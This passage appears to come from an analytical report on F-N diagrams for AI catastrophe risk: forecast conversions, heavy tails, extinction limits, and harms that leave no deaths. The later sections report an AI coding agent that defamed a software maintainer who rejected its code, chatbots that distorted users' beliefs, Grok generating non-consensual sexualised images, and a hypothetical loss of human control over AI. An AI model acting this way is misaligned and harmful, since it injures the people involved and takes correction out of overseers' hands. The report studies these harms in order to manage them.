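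One forecasting question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military AI.

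The other question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

To put these forecasts on an F-N diagram, an analyst has to turn them into yearly frequencies. If P is the probability of at least one event in T years, the earlier formula for a steady rate rearranges to:

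F = −ln(1 − P) / T

The survey took place about 24.6 years before the end of 2050. The median expert's 62% therefore converts to a rate of −ln(0.38)/24.6, or about 0.039 a year.

| Event | Forecast | Probability by end of 2050 | Rate per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Median expert | 62% | 0.039 | 25 years |
| Same | Median superforecaster | 70% | 0.049 | 20 years |
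| Same | Median member of the public | 35% | 0.018 | 57 years |
| Over 10% of humanity killed | Median expert, slow progress | 1% | 0.0004 | 2,400 years |
| Same | Median expert, rapid progress | 5% | 0.002 | 480 years |

### A line between two points

A death toll of a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, is roughly 17 million times a death toll of 50. Between those two tolls, the expert rate falls by a factor of only 96 in the slow-progress scenario and 19 in the rapid-progress one. On logarithmic axes, straight lines between the points have slopes of about −0.3 and −0.2, respectively.

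These lines are much flatter than the British criterion lines, which have a risk-neutral slope of −1. A line with that slope, starting from 0.039 a year at 50 deaths, would allow a catastrophe with 830 million deaths about once in 420 million years. The panel's estimated frequency for slow progress is more than 170,000 times as high. The experts therefore expect huge disasters to be far more common, relative to small ones, than a risk-neutral line would allow.

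One of several faults in the calculation is that the first question combines deaths with money, so a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody would count. The frequency of events with at least 50 deaths must therefore be lower than 0.039, perhaps much lower. Correcting this would make the line flatter. If only a tenth of these events killed at least 50 people, the slopes would be about −0.14 and −0.04.

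The first forecast also covers every possible rate of AI progress, while the second assumes a scenario of rapid progress. Rapid progress would probably make the smaller event more likely too. If the smaller event's probability in that scenario were 90%, the slope would be −0.23 instead of −0.18. The difference is small because the two points are far apart.

Another problem with using medians is that the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Calculating a slope for each expert and then taking the median would be better. The institute did something similar when it calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk. The median ratio was 67% in the rapid scenario.

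A constant rate fits the forecasts fairly well. The experts thought that if the smaller event happens, it has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Combined with the 62%, and counting to the end of each year, this gives rates of about 0.03 a year until 2031, 0.05 from then until 2035 and 0.04 after that. For the catastrophe under rapid progress, the forecasts of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 give about 0.002 a year until 2050 and 0.001 afterwards. Under slow progress, the rate more than doubles after 2030, from about 0.0002 to 0.0005, and then falls again.

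These forecasts may not describe frequencies at all. An expert who gives a 5% probability may think there is a 5% chance that AI turns out to be uncontrollable, and that otherwise the catastrophe never happens. That is different from expecting one catastrophe every 480 years. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the expert is assigning probabilities to different curves, and the rate of 0.002 is an average of them. The two sizes of event may also affect each other, since some forecasters expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

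The second question also counts deaths over five years rather than in a single event, so several related disasters could add up to the total.

Finally, two points don't determine a curve. The straight line for slow progress gives a frequency of about 0.0026 a year at one million deaths, but the panel gave no forecast for events of that size. Because an F-N curve can't rise, the panel's figures imply only that the frequency is between 0.0004 and 0.039 a year, a range of almost a hundredfold.

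None of these faults would bring the slope close to −1. For that, the experts would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands about at least one of the two events, most likely the catastrophe. They could be that wrong, since nobody has a track record of predicting the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The slope is best treated as a summary of the experts' beliefs, and it gives little information about how often AI will cause disasters.

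### Prediction markets

Prediction markets have covered some of the missing sizes. On the website Manifold, people bet on questions, mostly with play money, and the price of a "yes" serves as an estimate of its probability. *The curve of AI death* explains that one series of questions was meant to show how the probability falls as the death toll rises. Bets on human extinction are a poor guide because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened. Markets on 1,000 or 100,000 deaths largely avoid that problem, but few people want to wait years for a small profit.

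The results show how unreliable a market with few traders can be. When *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared the prices, they implied a 55% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance of one killing at least 10,000. These can't both be right, because an F-N curve can't rise as the death toll increases. A trader could have profited by betting on the smaller disaster and against the larger one, but fewer than 15 people had traded in most of these markets.

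Another market came closer to covering a whole curve. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* divided the harm that could occur within a three-day period by 2027 into six bands. Adding up the bands' probabilities, starting with the greatest harm, gives the chance of exceeding each size.

| Harm of at least | Probability |
|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $100 million | 35% |
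| 500 deaths or $500 million | 21% |
| 1,000 deaths or $1 billion | 15% |
| 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | 10% |
| 100,000 deaths or $100 billion | 5% |

Converting the first and last rows to rates gives a slope of about −0.3, which matches the panel's figure for slow progress, probably by coincidence. The market had three traders, and each of the three largest bands had a probability of 5%, which looks more like a default setting than a considered forecast.

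On Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting, the probability of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 was 80%. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, it was 25%. The slope between these two points is about −0.75 if harm is measured in deaths, which rise by a factor of 10, but about −0.3 if it is measured in dollars, which rise by a factor of 200. An analyst can't tell which slope is right without knowing which kind of harm the forecasters had in mind.

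Nearly all these questions combine deaths and money, but at very different exchange rates. The panel's thresholds equate one death with $2 billion. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, and another Manifold question, with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, implies $100,000 per death. If a curve combined these questions, its horizontal axis would measure harm differently at each point.

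The rules also differ on what counts as an event and when AI is responsible. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* counts deaths spread over months if the same AI problem caused them, but excludes cases in which the AI correctly followed an authorised person's orders. Another Manifold question, about 1,000 deaths, would add up the deaths from separate self-driving crashes, which an F-N diagram would show as many small events. The creator of the first series was undecided about whether to count a pandemic if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, a decision that could determine almost the whole right-hand side of a curve.

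Better questions would fix many of these problems with little extra work. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask the same experts how many AI-caused events they expect with at least 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, all within the same period and assuming the same rate of AI progress. It could leave money out of the questions and define in advance what counts as one event. The answers would still be opinions, but each expert's answers would form a curve, and the gaps between the curves would show how much the experts disagree at each size. Researchers could then compare the left end of the curves, which covers the smallest events, with real accidents if more countries required companies to report deaths and usage, as California does for driverless cars.

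## Does the diagram still work for catastrophes that could kill millions or everyone?

Even at this scale, an F-N diagram shows a rare catastrophe that an average would hide. An activity that kills 100 people a year in separate accidents has the same expected deaths as one with a 1-in-10-million chance each year of killing a billion people. On an F-N diagram, the first activity's curve ends at one death, while the second's stays level at 0.0000001 a year up to a billion deaths.

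It is much harder to decide whether such a curve is acceptable, partly because the far right of the curve, which analysts know least about, can account for most of the expected deaths, as with the invented AI service.

### Which events supply the expected deaths?

If a curve is straight on logarithmic axes, F(N) is proportional to N^(−a). Each step to events ten times larger multiplies the deaths per event by 10 and divides the frequency by 10^a. Each step therefore contributes a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before if a is 2, the same number if a is 1, and about 3.2 times as many if a is 0.5. The table gives the shares of expected deaths for a curve that runs from one death to a million.

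| Size of event | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 deaths | 90% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10 to 100 | 9% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.09% | 17% | 7% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.009% | 17% | 22% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.0009% | 17% | 68% |

Extending the curve from a million deaths to a billion would hardly change the average if a is 2, but would raise it by half if a is 1 and about 32-fold if a is 0.5. In that last case, an analyst who stopped at a million deaths would miss 97% of the expected deaths.

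A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of the largest event. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the financial losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. With that exponent, about half the expected loss would come from events at least a tenth the size of the largest possible. The expert forecasts for AI imply even flatter slopes, with 80% or more of the expected deaths coming from such events.

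### What epidemics reveal about heavy tails

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated a at about 0.62. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. They estimated this average at 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above that size, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

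*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) shows how much this average depends on how the curve ends. If an analyst cuts the curve off at a world population of 8 billion, the average is about 18 million. But continuing it in a straight line past 8 billion implies about a 0.14% chance that an epidemic above the 200,000 mark would kill more people than exist. Treating that 0.14% as epidemics that kill everyone raises the average to 30 million, while some more gradual cutoffs lower it to about 3 million. The record has only 25 such epidemics above the 200,000 mark, or about one a century. At that rate, a 0.14% outcome would occur about once in 70,000 years, so the data aren't enough to determine which ending is right.

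The data may not even establish a heavy tail. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that distributions without a heavy tail could fit the same death counts equally well. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of a is also uncertain. Two standard errors either side of it span about 0.4 to 1.7, and if a is above 1, the average would be finite even without a limit on population.

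AI has no comparable record. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which an AI system passes a critical threshold and jumps to a harmful state. In its worked example, harm grows with how far the system overshoots the threshold. The harm follows a power law only if the overshoot does too, and nobody has measured whether it does. The model describes how a heavy tail could arise but gives little reason to expect one.

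This is a bigger problem for the average than for the diagram. Analysts who disagree about the last part of a curve can still draw the rest together and mark where their estimates diverge. Once they reduce the curve to an average, that disagreement affects the whole result.

### Kent and the collider

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would destroy the Earth by converting everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments against this. Two groups also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars. Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe was below 2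 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the other group, Busza and colleagues, allowed 60,000. Kent thought the government would clearly never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. After Kent criticised a first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

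The figure of 120 can make the risk look too large or too small. It is an upper bound if the assumptions hold, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. It is also easy to misread as a forecast, although by far the most likely outcome was no deaths. But Kent treats a risk of this size as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, because most people would put extra weight on avoiding a disaster that kills everyone, and because the figure leaves out all future generations.

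An F-N diagram avoids the misreading. If the risk were as high as the bound, the curve would be flat at 2 in a billion a year from one death to 6 billion. It would stay below the British line for one industrial site, 0.01/N, up to 5 million deaths. At 6 billion, it would be 1,200 times higher than the line allows. Readers would see at once that the curve exceeds the line only at the right-hand edge, but they would still need a reason to trust the line there.

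### Limits that nobody can check

Regulators drew their lines for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, but an analyst can use the same formulas to extend the lines to the whole world population. The table compares the results with two limits that Kent discusses.

| Basis for the limit | Highest frequency of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| No higher than the risk from a large asteroid | 1 in 1 billion a year |
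| British line, 0.01/N, at 8.2 billion deaths | 1 in 820 billion a year |
| British rule for radioactive waste, scaled up | 1 in 1,000 trillion a year |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N², at 8.2 billion deaths | 1 in 67 billion trillion a year |

The Dutch limit, about 1.5 in 10^23 a year, allows one event in nearly five trillion times the age of the universe. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, but by 82 billion at the end of the axis. Small differences of judgement about chemical plants become an absurd disagreement about extinction, which neither country intended its line to cover.

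The scaled-up radiation rule has a similar weakness. British guidance for waste sites limited the yearly risk to 1 in a million for events that Kent takes to kill about five people. Raising the death toll to 6 billion while keeping expected deaths constant lowers the limit to about 1 in 1,000 trillion. Kent's argument works well for showing that the collider bounds were inconsistent with existing policy, but no one could confirm that a technology met such a limit. Busza and colleagues had 4.5 billion years of the Moon's history as evidence, and their bounds for a ten-year run still ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions. AI has no comparable natural record to use as evidence.

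The asteroid comparison at least uses a risk that scientists can estimate, but Kent asks why one danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Everyone will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that this hardly changes the total number of deaths.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online post that collects safety limits from many industries, suggests a way to avoid extrapolation. It argues that the limit for human extinction should be considerably stricter than the limit for a collapsing skyscraper. The American standard it lists for the most serious failures of hospitals and other essential buildings aims for about 1 in 10 million a year. That figure can serve as a ceiling for the extinction limit, so no one has to defend a far smaller extrapolated number.

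### An event that can happen only once

A frequency of once in 50 years makes sense for a factory fire because fires can recur, but humanity can go extinct only once. For one-time events, Kaplan and Garrick define a degree of belief by comparison with a lottery. Giving extinction a 1% probability means being as confident of it as of drawing one of ten marked coupons from a basket of 1,000. This comparison gives the probability a meaning but doesn't determine how to spread it over years.

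Analysts can manipulate the result by choosing the period. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone is a rate of about 0.002 a year if spread over 25 years, but 0.00005 a year if spread over 1,000 years. The longer period lowers the curve by a factor of 40, although nothing has become safer. For a one-off danger like this, an analyst should state the total probability and the period it covers, and a regulator should set the limit in the same form.

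Even physicists have misread such rates. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that bound, the expected number of catastrophes over the period would be one, and Kent pointed out that the Earth could well be destroyed during it. If the yearly risk were constant at that level, the probability of destruction would be 63%.

Ordinary criterion lines also depend on people being able to learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines ground the model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that existential failures differ in kind because society can't tolerate even one. That rules out learning by trial and error, but a limit is still needed because no one can prove that an activity's risk is exactly zero.

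### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A computed probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this as a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Mangano spoke of a much smaller probability, below 10^(−40), that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the total would still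 be about one in a million.

Dar and colleagues' safety argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) after it had run for five years. The case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless, but that evidence is weak because nobody would be around to notice if they weren't. After correcting for this, their upper bound on the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year.

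The weak point in this method is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the correction would be negligible, so the formula doesn't show that a danger is real. It does show that a very low point on an F-N curve needs support from several independent arguments, because a single calculation can't justify that much confidence.

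Forecasts for AI have a different problem because the probabilities are not tiny. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts dispute both how catastrophic scenarios would unfold and what numbers to put into them. If a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe but has a 50% chance of being badly wrong, the formula gives a range of 2.5% to 52.5%. An uncertainty band that covers only the model's inputs would be much too narrow. Correcting for model error could also lower the 5% estimate, whereas it would nearly always raise an estimate of one in a billion.

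### Where the axis ends

The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, so it can't go beyond the number of people alive. A disaster that kills everyone is plotted at 8.2 billion deaths, and one that kills 99% of people at about 8.1 billion. On a chart with two centimetres for each factor of ten, these points are less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, even though the second disaster leaves 82 million survivors who might rebuild.

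Many ethicists think it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Kent roughly estimates that if 10 billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10^17 future lives, or 10 million for every person alive now. Counting those lives equally with present ones would tighten the radiation rule's limit to 1 in 10^22 a year. Ord and colleagues also think the loss of humanity's future may be the greatest part of the harm.

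Some dispute this because people who never come to exist can't suffer from missing out, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss. Someone who counts only the living can leave the axis as it is. But placing the two disasters at almost the same point assumes that view without stating it.

Extending the axis to 10^17 would not help much, because the position of extinction would then depend on a guess about the next billion years, and imaginary deaths would be plotted alongside real ones. A death count also doesn't show whether an outcome is permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates catastrophes that allow recovery from existential ones that do not, and notes that existential catastrophes need not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilisation's capacity and people's meaningful agency as separate dimensions that need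 not share a scale. It would be simpler to end the curve short of extinction and state the probability of extinction next to it, with its own limit.

### A rough curve or an unstated judgement

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against leaving out the right-hand side of the diagram because of these problems. Doing nothing is also a choice, and rough, disputed probabilities are the only basis available for deciding. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Kaplan and Garrick similarly reject the complaint that there is too little data to use probability, since they regard probability as the way to handle a lack of data.

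A bad number can also be better than an unstated judgement, because others can object to it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. Still, others could object that, with about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

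Readers may mistake a rough number for a measurement. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against regulations that require "fake low probabilities", which AI companies would then support with clever experiments. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and leave that decision to others. Their objection is a good reason to have different people draw the curve and the limit, and it applies at least as strongly when nobody writes down either one.

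Ord and colleagues say a whole curve also lets people compare its predictions for smaller, more common disasters with what happens. This would expose some bad models of AI risk, but only where small and large disasters have the same causes. For example, a model's correct forecast of deaths from faulty medical advice is little evidence that it can forecast deaths from an engineered epidemic.

A rough estimate can also be good enough when it is far from any plausible limit. Under slow AI progress, the median expert's forecast for the death of a tenth of humanity converts to a probability of about 0.0004 a year, which is 4,000 times the American target for the most serious failures of a hospital building. Anyone who thinks AI already meets even that target has to explain why the forecast is thousands of times too high. People could instead argue that AI's benefits justify a higher limit, but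 they would then have to specify it.

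## Which AI harms leave no mark on the diagram, and why?

An F-N diagram can show a catastrophe that kills millions of people, though such a catastrophe is hard to judge on it. Many other AI harms are missing from the diagram or appear only at the far left. Some events kill nobody, and some harms have no event to count. Deaths may come one at a time, or so indirectly that nobody can show what caused them. People can also lose control of an AI system without anyone dying. Better data would correct some of these omissions, but others would remain because the axes measure only how often events happen and how many people they kill.

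### Events that kill nobody

An event without deaths can't be plotted on an F-N diagram, whatever other harm it caused, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI. That scam would not change the diagram, and neither would one a thousand times larger.

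A curve based on past deaths also leaves out near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that gave access to accounts, some of which could spend money. Because the researchers reported the problem responsibly, the exposure ended within hours and did little harm. A curve calculated from scenarios can include the deaths that a similar exposure might cause next time, but it would still leave out the theft of money or private data.

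### Harm without an event

Some harms build up without any single incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives as examples AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. In an earlier analysis of the tracker's data, MIT found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on the environment, because the news rarely reports electricity use as an incident.

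Gomez and colleagues call some of these harms standing conditions, meaning continuing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual erosion of reliable information. Unlike a hazard, a standing condition is already causing harm.

Even a standing condition that kills people is hard to plot, because F(N) is a number of events per year. An analyst could call each year or each month one event, but the choice would determine the result. Suppose one such condition causes 1,200 deaths a year, spread evenly. The table shows three ways of counting these deaths and compares each with the Dutch line for industrial plants, 0.001/N², which starts at ten deaths.

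| What counts as one event | Deaths per event | Events per year | Compared with the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of the condition | 1,200 | 1 | 1.4 billion times too frequent |
| A month of the condition | 100 | 12 | 120 million times too frequent |
| Each death | 1 | 1,200 | The line does not apply |

Expected deaths are 1,200 a year in every row. Splitting an event into smaller ones raises the frequency by the same factor as it lowers the death toll, so the excess over a risk-neutral line, such as the British 0.01/N, would also be the same in every row. But the curve would have a different shape in each row, and none of those shapes would correspond to actual events.

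### Deaths that come one at a time

An F-N diagram counts separate deaths from AI as separate events, as it does with road deaths. If dangerous medical advice from AI systems kills 100 people separately in a year, F(1) rises by 100 and F(100) does not change.

The 100 separate deaths therefore appear on the diagram, but only at its left edge, and a line that starts at ten deaths does not cover them. Laws can have the same gap. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 refers to a "single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. But DORA, the European Union's rules on computer failures in finance, requires firms to combine related failures with the same root cause.

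An F-N diagram could follow the same rule. If one faulty chatbot update led to 100 deaths in different towns over several months, the analyst could plot a single event at N = 100. This would help a regulator looking for dangerous updates, but it would make the curve a worse guide for emergency services, which need to know how many people may need help at once. The expected number of deaths would include all 100 however the analyst grouped them.

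### Deaths nobody can trace to AI

Analysts can plot a death only if they attribute it to the activity, and people can disagree about whether a death has the direct link to AI that CSET requires. For example, Gomez and colleagues excluded a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The researchers excluded the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not one of its causes. Someone who thinks a company has a duty to warn might count those deaths.

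The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues found that this can't be determined for a single conversation about mental health, because AI is one influence among many. They suggest asking instead whether a pattern of use raises the rate of harm above normal.

This could work if a chatbot has enough users. Suppose that among a million users, 100 would normally die by suicide in a year, and the chatbot raises this by 10%. The total becomes 110, but a number of this size varies by about ten from year to year by chance, so nobody would notice the increase. Among 100 million users, the total would rise from 10,000 to 11,000. Chance variation would be only about 100, so the increase would be obvious.

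The analyst could then add 1,000 to F(1) without knowing which 1,000 people would otherwise have lived. But the comparison is fair only if the groups started at similar risk, and people who confide in a chatbot may have been at greater risk to begin with.

### Control lost without deaths

In February 2026, an AI coding agent researched and publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed code change. Gomez and colleagues say that nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Nobody died, so the incident would not appear on an F-N diagram.

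A much larger loss of control could also leave no mark on the diagram. Suppose AI systems come to run a country's public services, and officials can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. If the services keep working, a curve based on recorded deaths would stay the same. A curve based on scenarios could include deaths that might follow, but not the loss of control itself.

Control can also shift gradually away from many individuals at once. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. According to Gomez and colleagues, it found severe potential for distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, and the rate increased between late 2024 and late 2025. These figures are for potential harm, but even confirmed harm of this kind would not affect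 the curve unless people died.

### The 2026 stress test

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom belong to a taskforce run by the organisation Arcadia Impact, wanted to know whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the incidents that matter. They wrote rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. An assessor works through eight criteria:

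1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers an international response before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
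5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on MIT's scale?
6. Does the response need countries to work together because the harm is spreading across borders?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems?

The possible results are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (sharing information or offering support) and "discard". The team applied the criteria to ten cases and asked what evidence would have been available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

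The last column of the table, which is not part of the test, applies the rules of an F-N diagram of past deaths to the cases as Gomez and colleagues describe them.

| Case | Result | Anything to plot? |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | No |
| Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | No |
| Exposed Moltbook database | Alert | No |
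| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Separate deaths, if AI was a cause |
| AI agent defamed a software maintainer | Alert | No |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, AI involvement unknown | Discard | No |
| Reported use of AI by Israel's military to choose targets | Discard | Yes, if deaths in war count |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn before a school shooting | Discard | Only if failing to warn counts as a cause |
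| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | No |
| Disinformation planted to enter AI training data | Escalate | No |

Seven of the ten cases have no deaths to plot, including four of the five that the team's rules would escalate. The rules discard the military case only because military uses are out of scope, though the team thought it would have been the most severe of the ten. An F-N diagram might treat this case better, because a death toll could show how serious it was. But F-N diagrams normally cover accidents, so an analyst would first have to decide whether to include deaths that someone intended.

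The rules worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) adds that some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

Ten cases can't show how often such rules fail. The team chose them to cover different kinds of risk, applied its own rules and made judgements that others might dispute. It also tested reporting rules rather than F-N diagrams. The test is still useful evidence about the diagrams because both methods need a cause, an event and a measure of severity, and the test shows what can go wrong with each of these three.

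### Millions of images and no severe harm

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student who found that strangers had used Grok to put her in a bikini and then in dental floss. She reported the images to X and got no response.

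Gomez and colleagues report that Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at peak that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. That figure, from a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, so the real peak was probably higher. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a total of around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, or more than 10,000 an hour. About 23,000 of them probably showed children.

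These counts depend on what each researcher considered sexualised. Oh found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 65% of a sample of 20,000 were, and from this estimated a total of 3 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. The harm is very large in scale by all three figures, but the OECD's monitor records it as one incident, and it adds nothing to an F-N curve.

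### What OpenAI measured

For psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues cite about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users, or 0.07%, with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This combines two findings that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports separately. The 0.07% covers users who show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", while 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reports that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

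Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The number with signs of suicidal planning was therefore more than twice the figure Gomez and colleagues use for all these problems together.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have had the same symptoms without it, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives. For example, if a condition affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 healthy people, about ten of every 11 people it flags are healthy. The figures still matter because a small change in how ChatGPT responds could affect hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people a week.

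### Why neither case reached the severe level

The severity scale in the stress test had ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and civil rights, but none for psychological harm. Its descriptions of severe harm referred to tangible outcomes, so distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity did not fit any of them. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both scored level 3, "substantial", in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these scores.

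It also did not account for who the victims were. It gave an image of a child the same score as an image of an adult, although the law treats the two very differently.

Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about why the two cases were escalated. In their main results, both cases meet the severity criterion once the assessor groups the incidents together. In their more detailed results, neither case reaches level 4 in any category, and both are escalated because the harm crossed borders. The detailed version is more convincing because it gives the scores. In it, Gomez and colleagues also call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

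MIT's current scale has 13 categories. It adds psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. This should fix part of the problem, but combining categories is harder. The levels are ranks, so adding four scores of 3 to get 12 would be meaningless. A rule could count three "substantial" harms as one severe harm, but someone would have to decide that three was the right number. Griesmeyer and Okrent saw the same difficulty in converting different harms to a single scale.

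### Four patterns behind missed incidents

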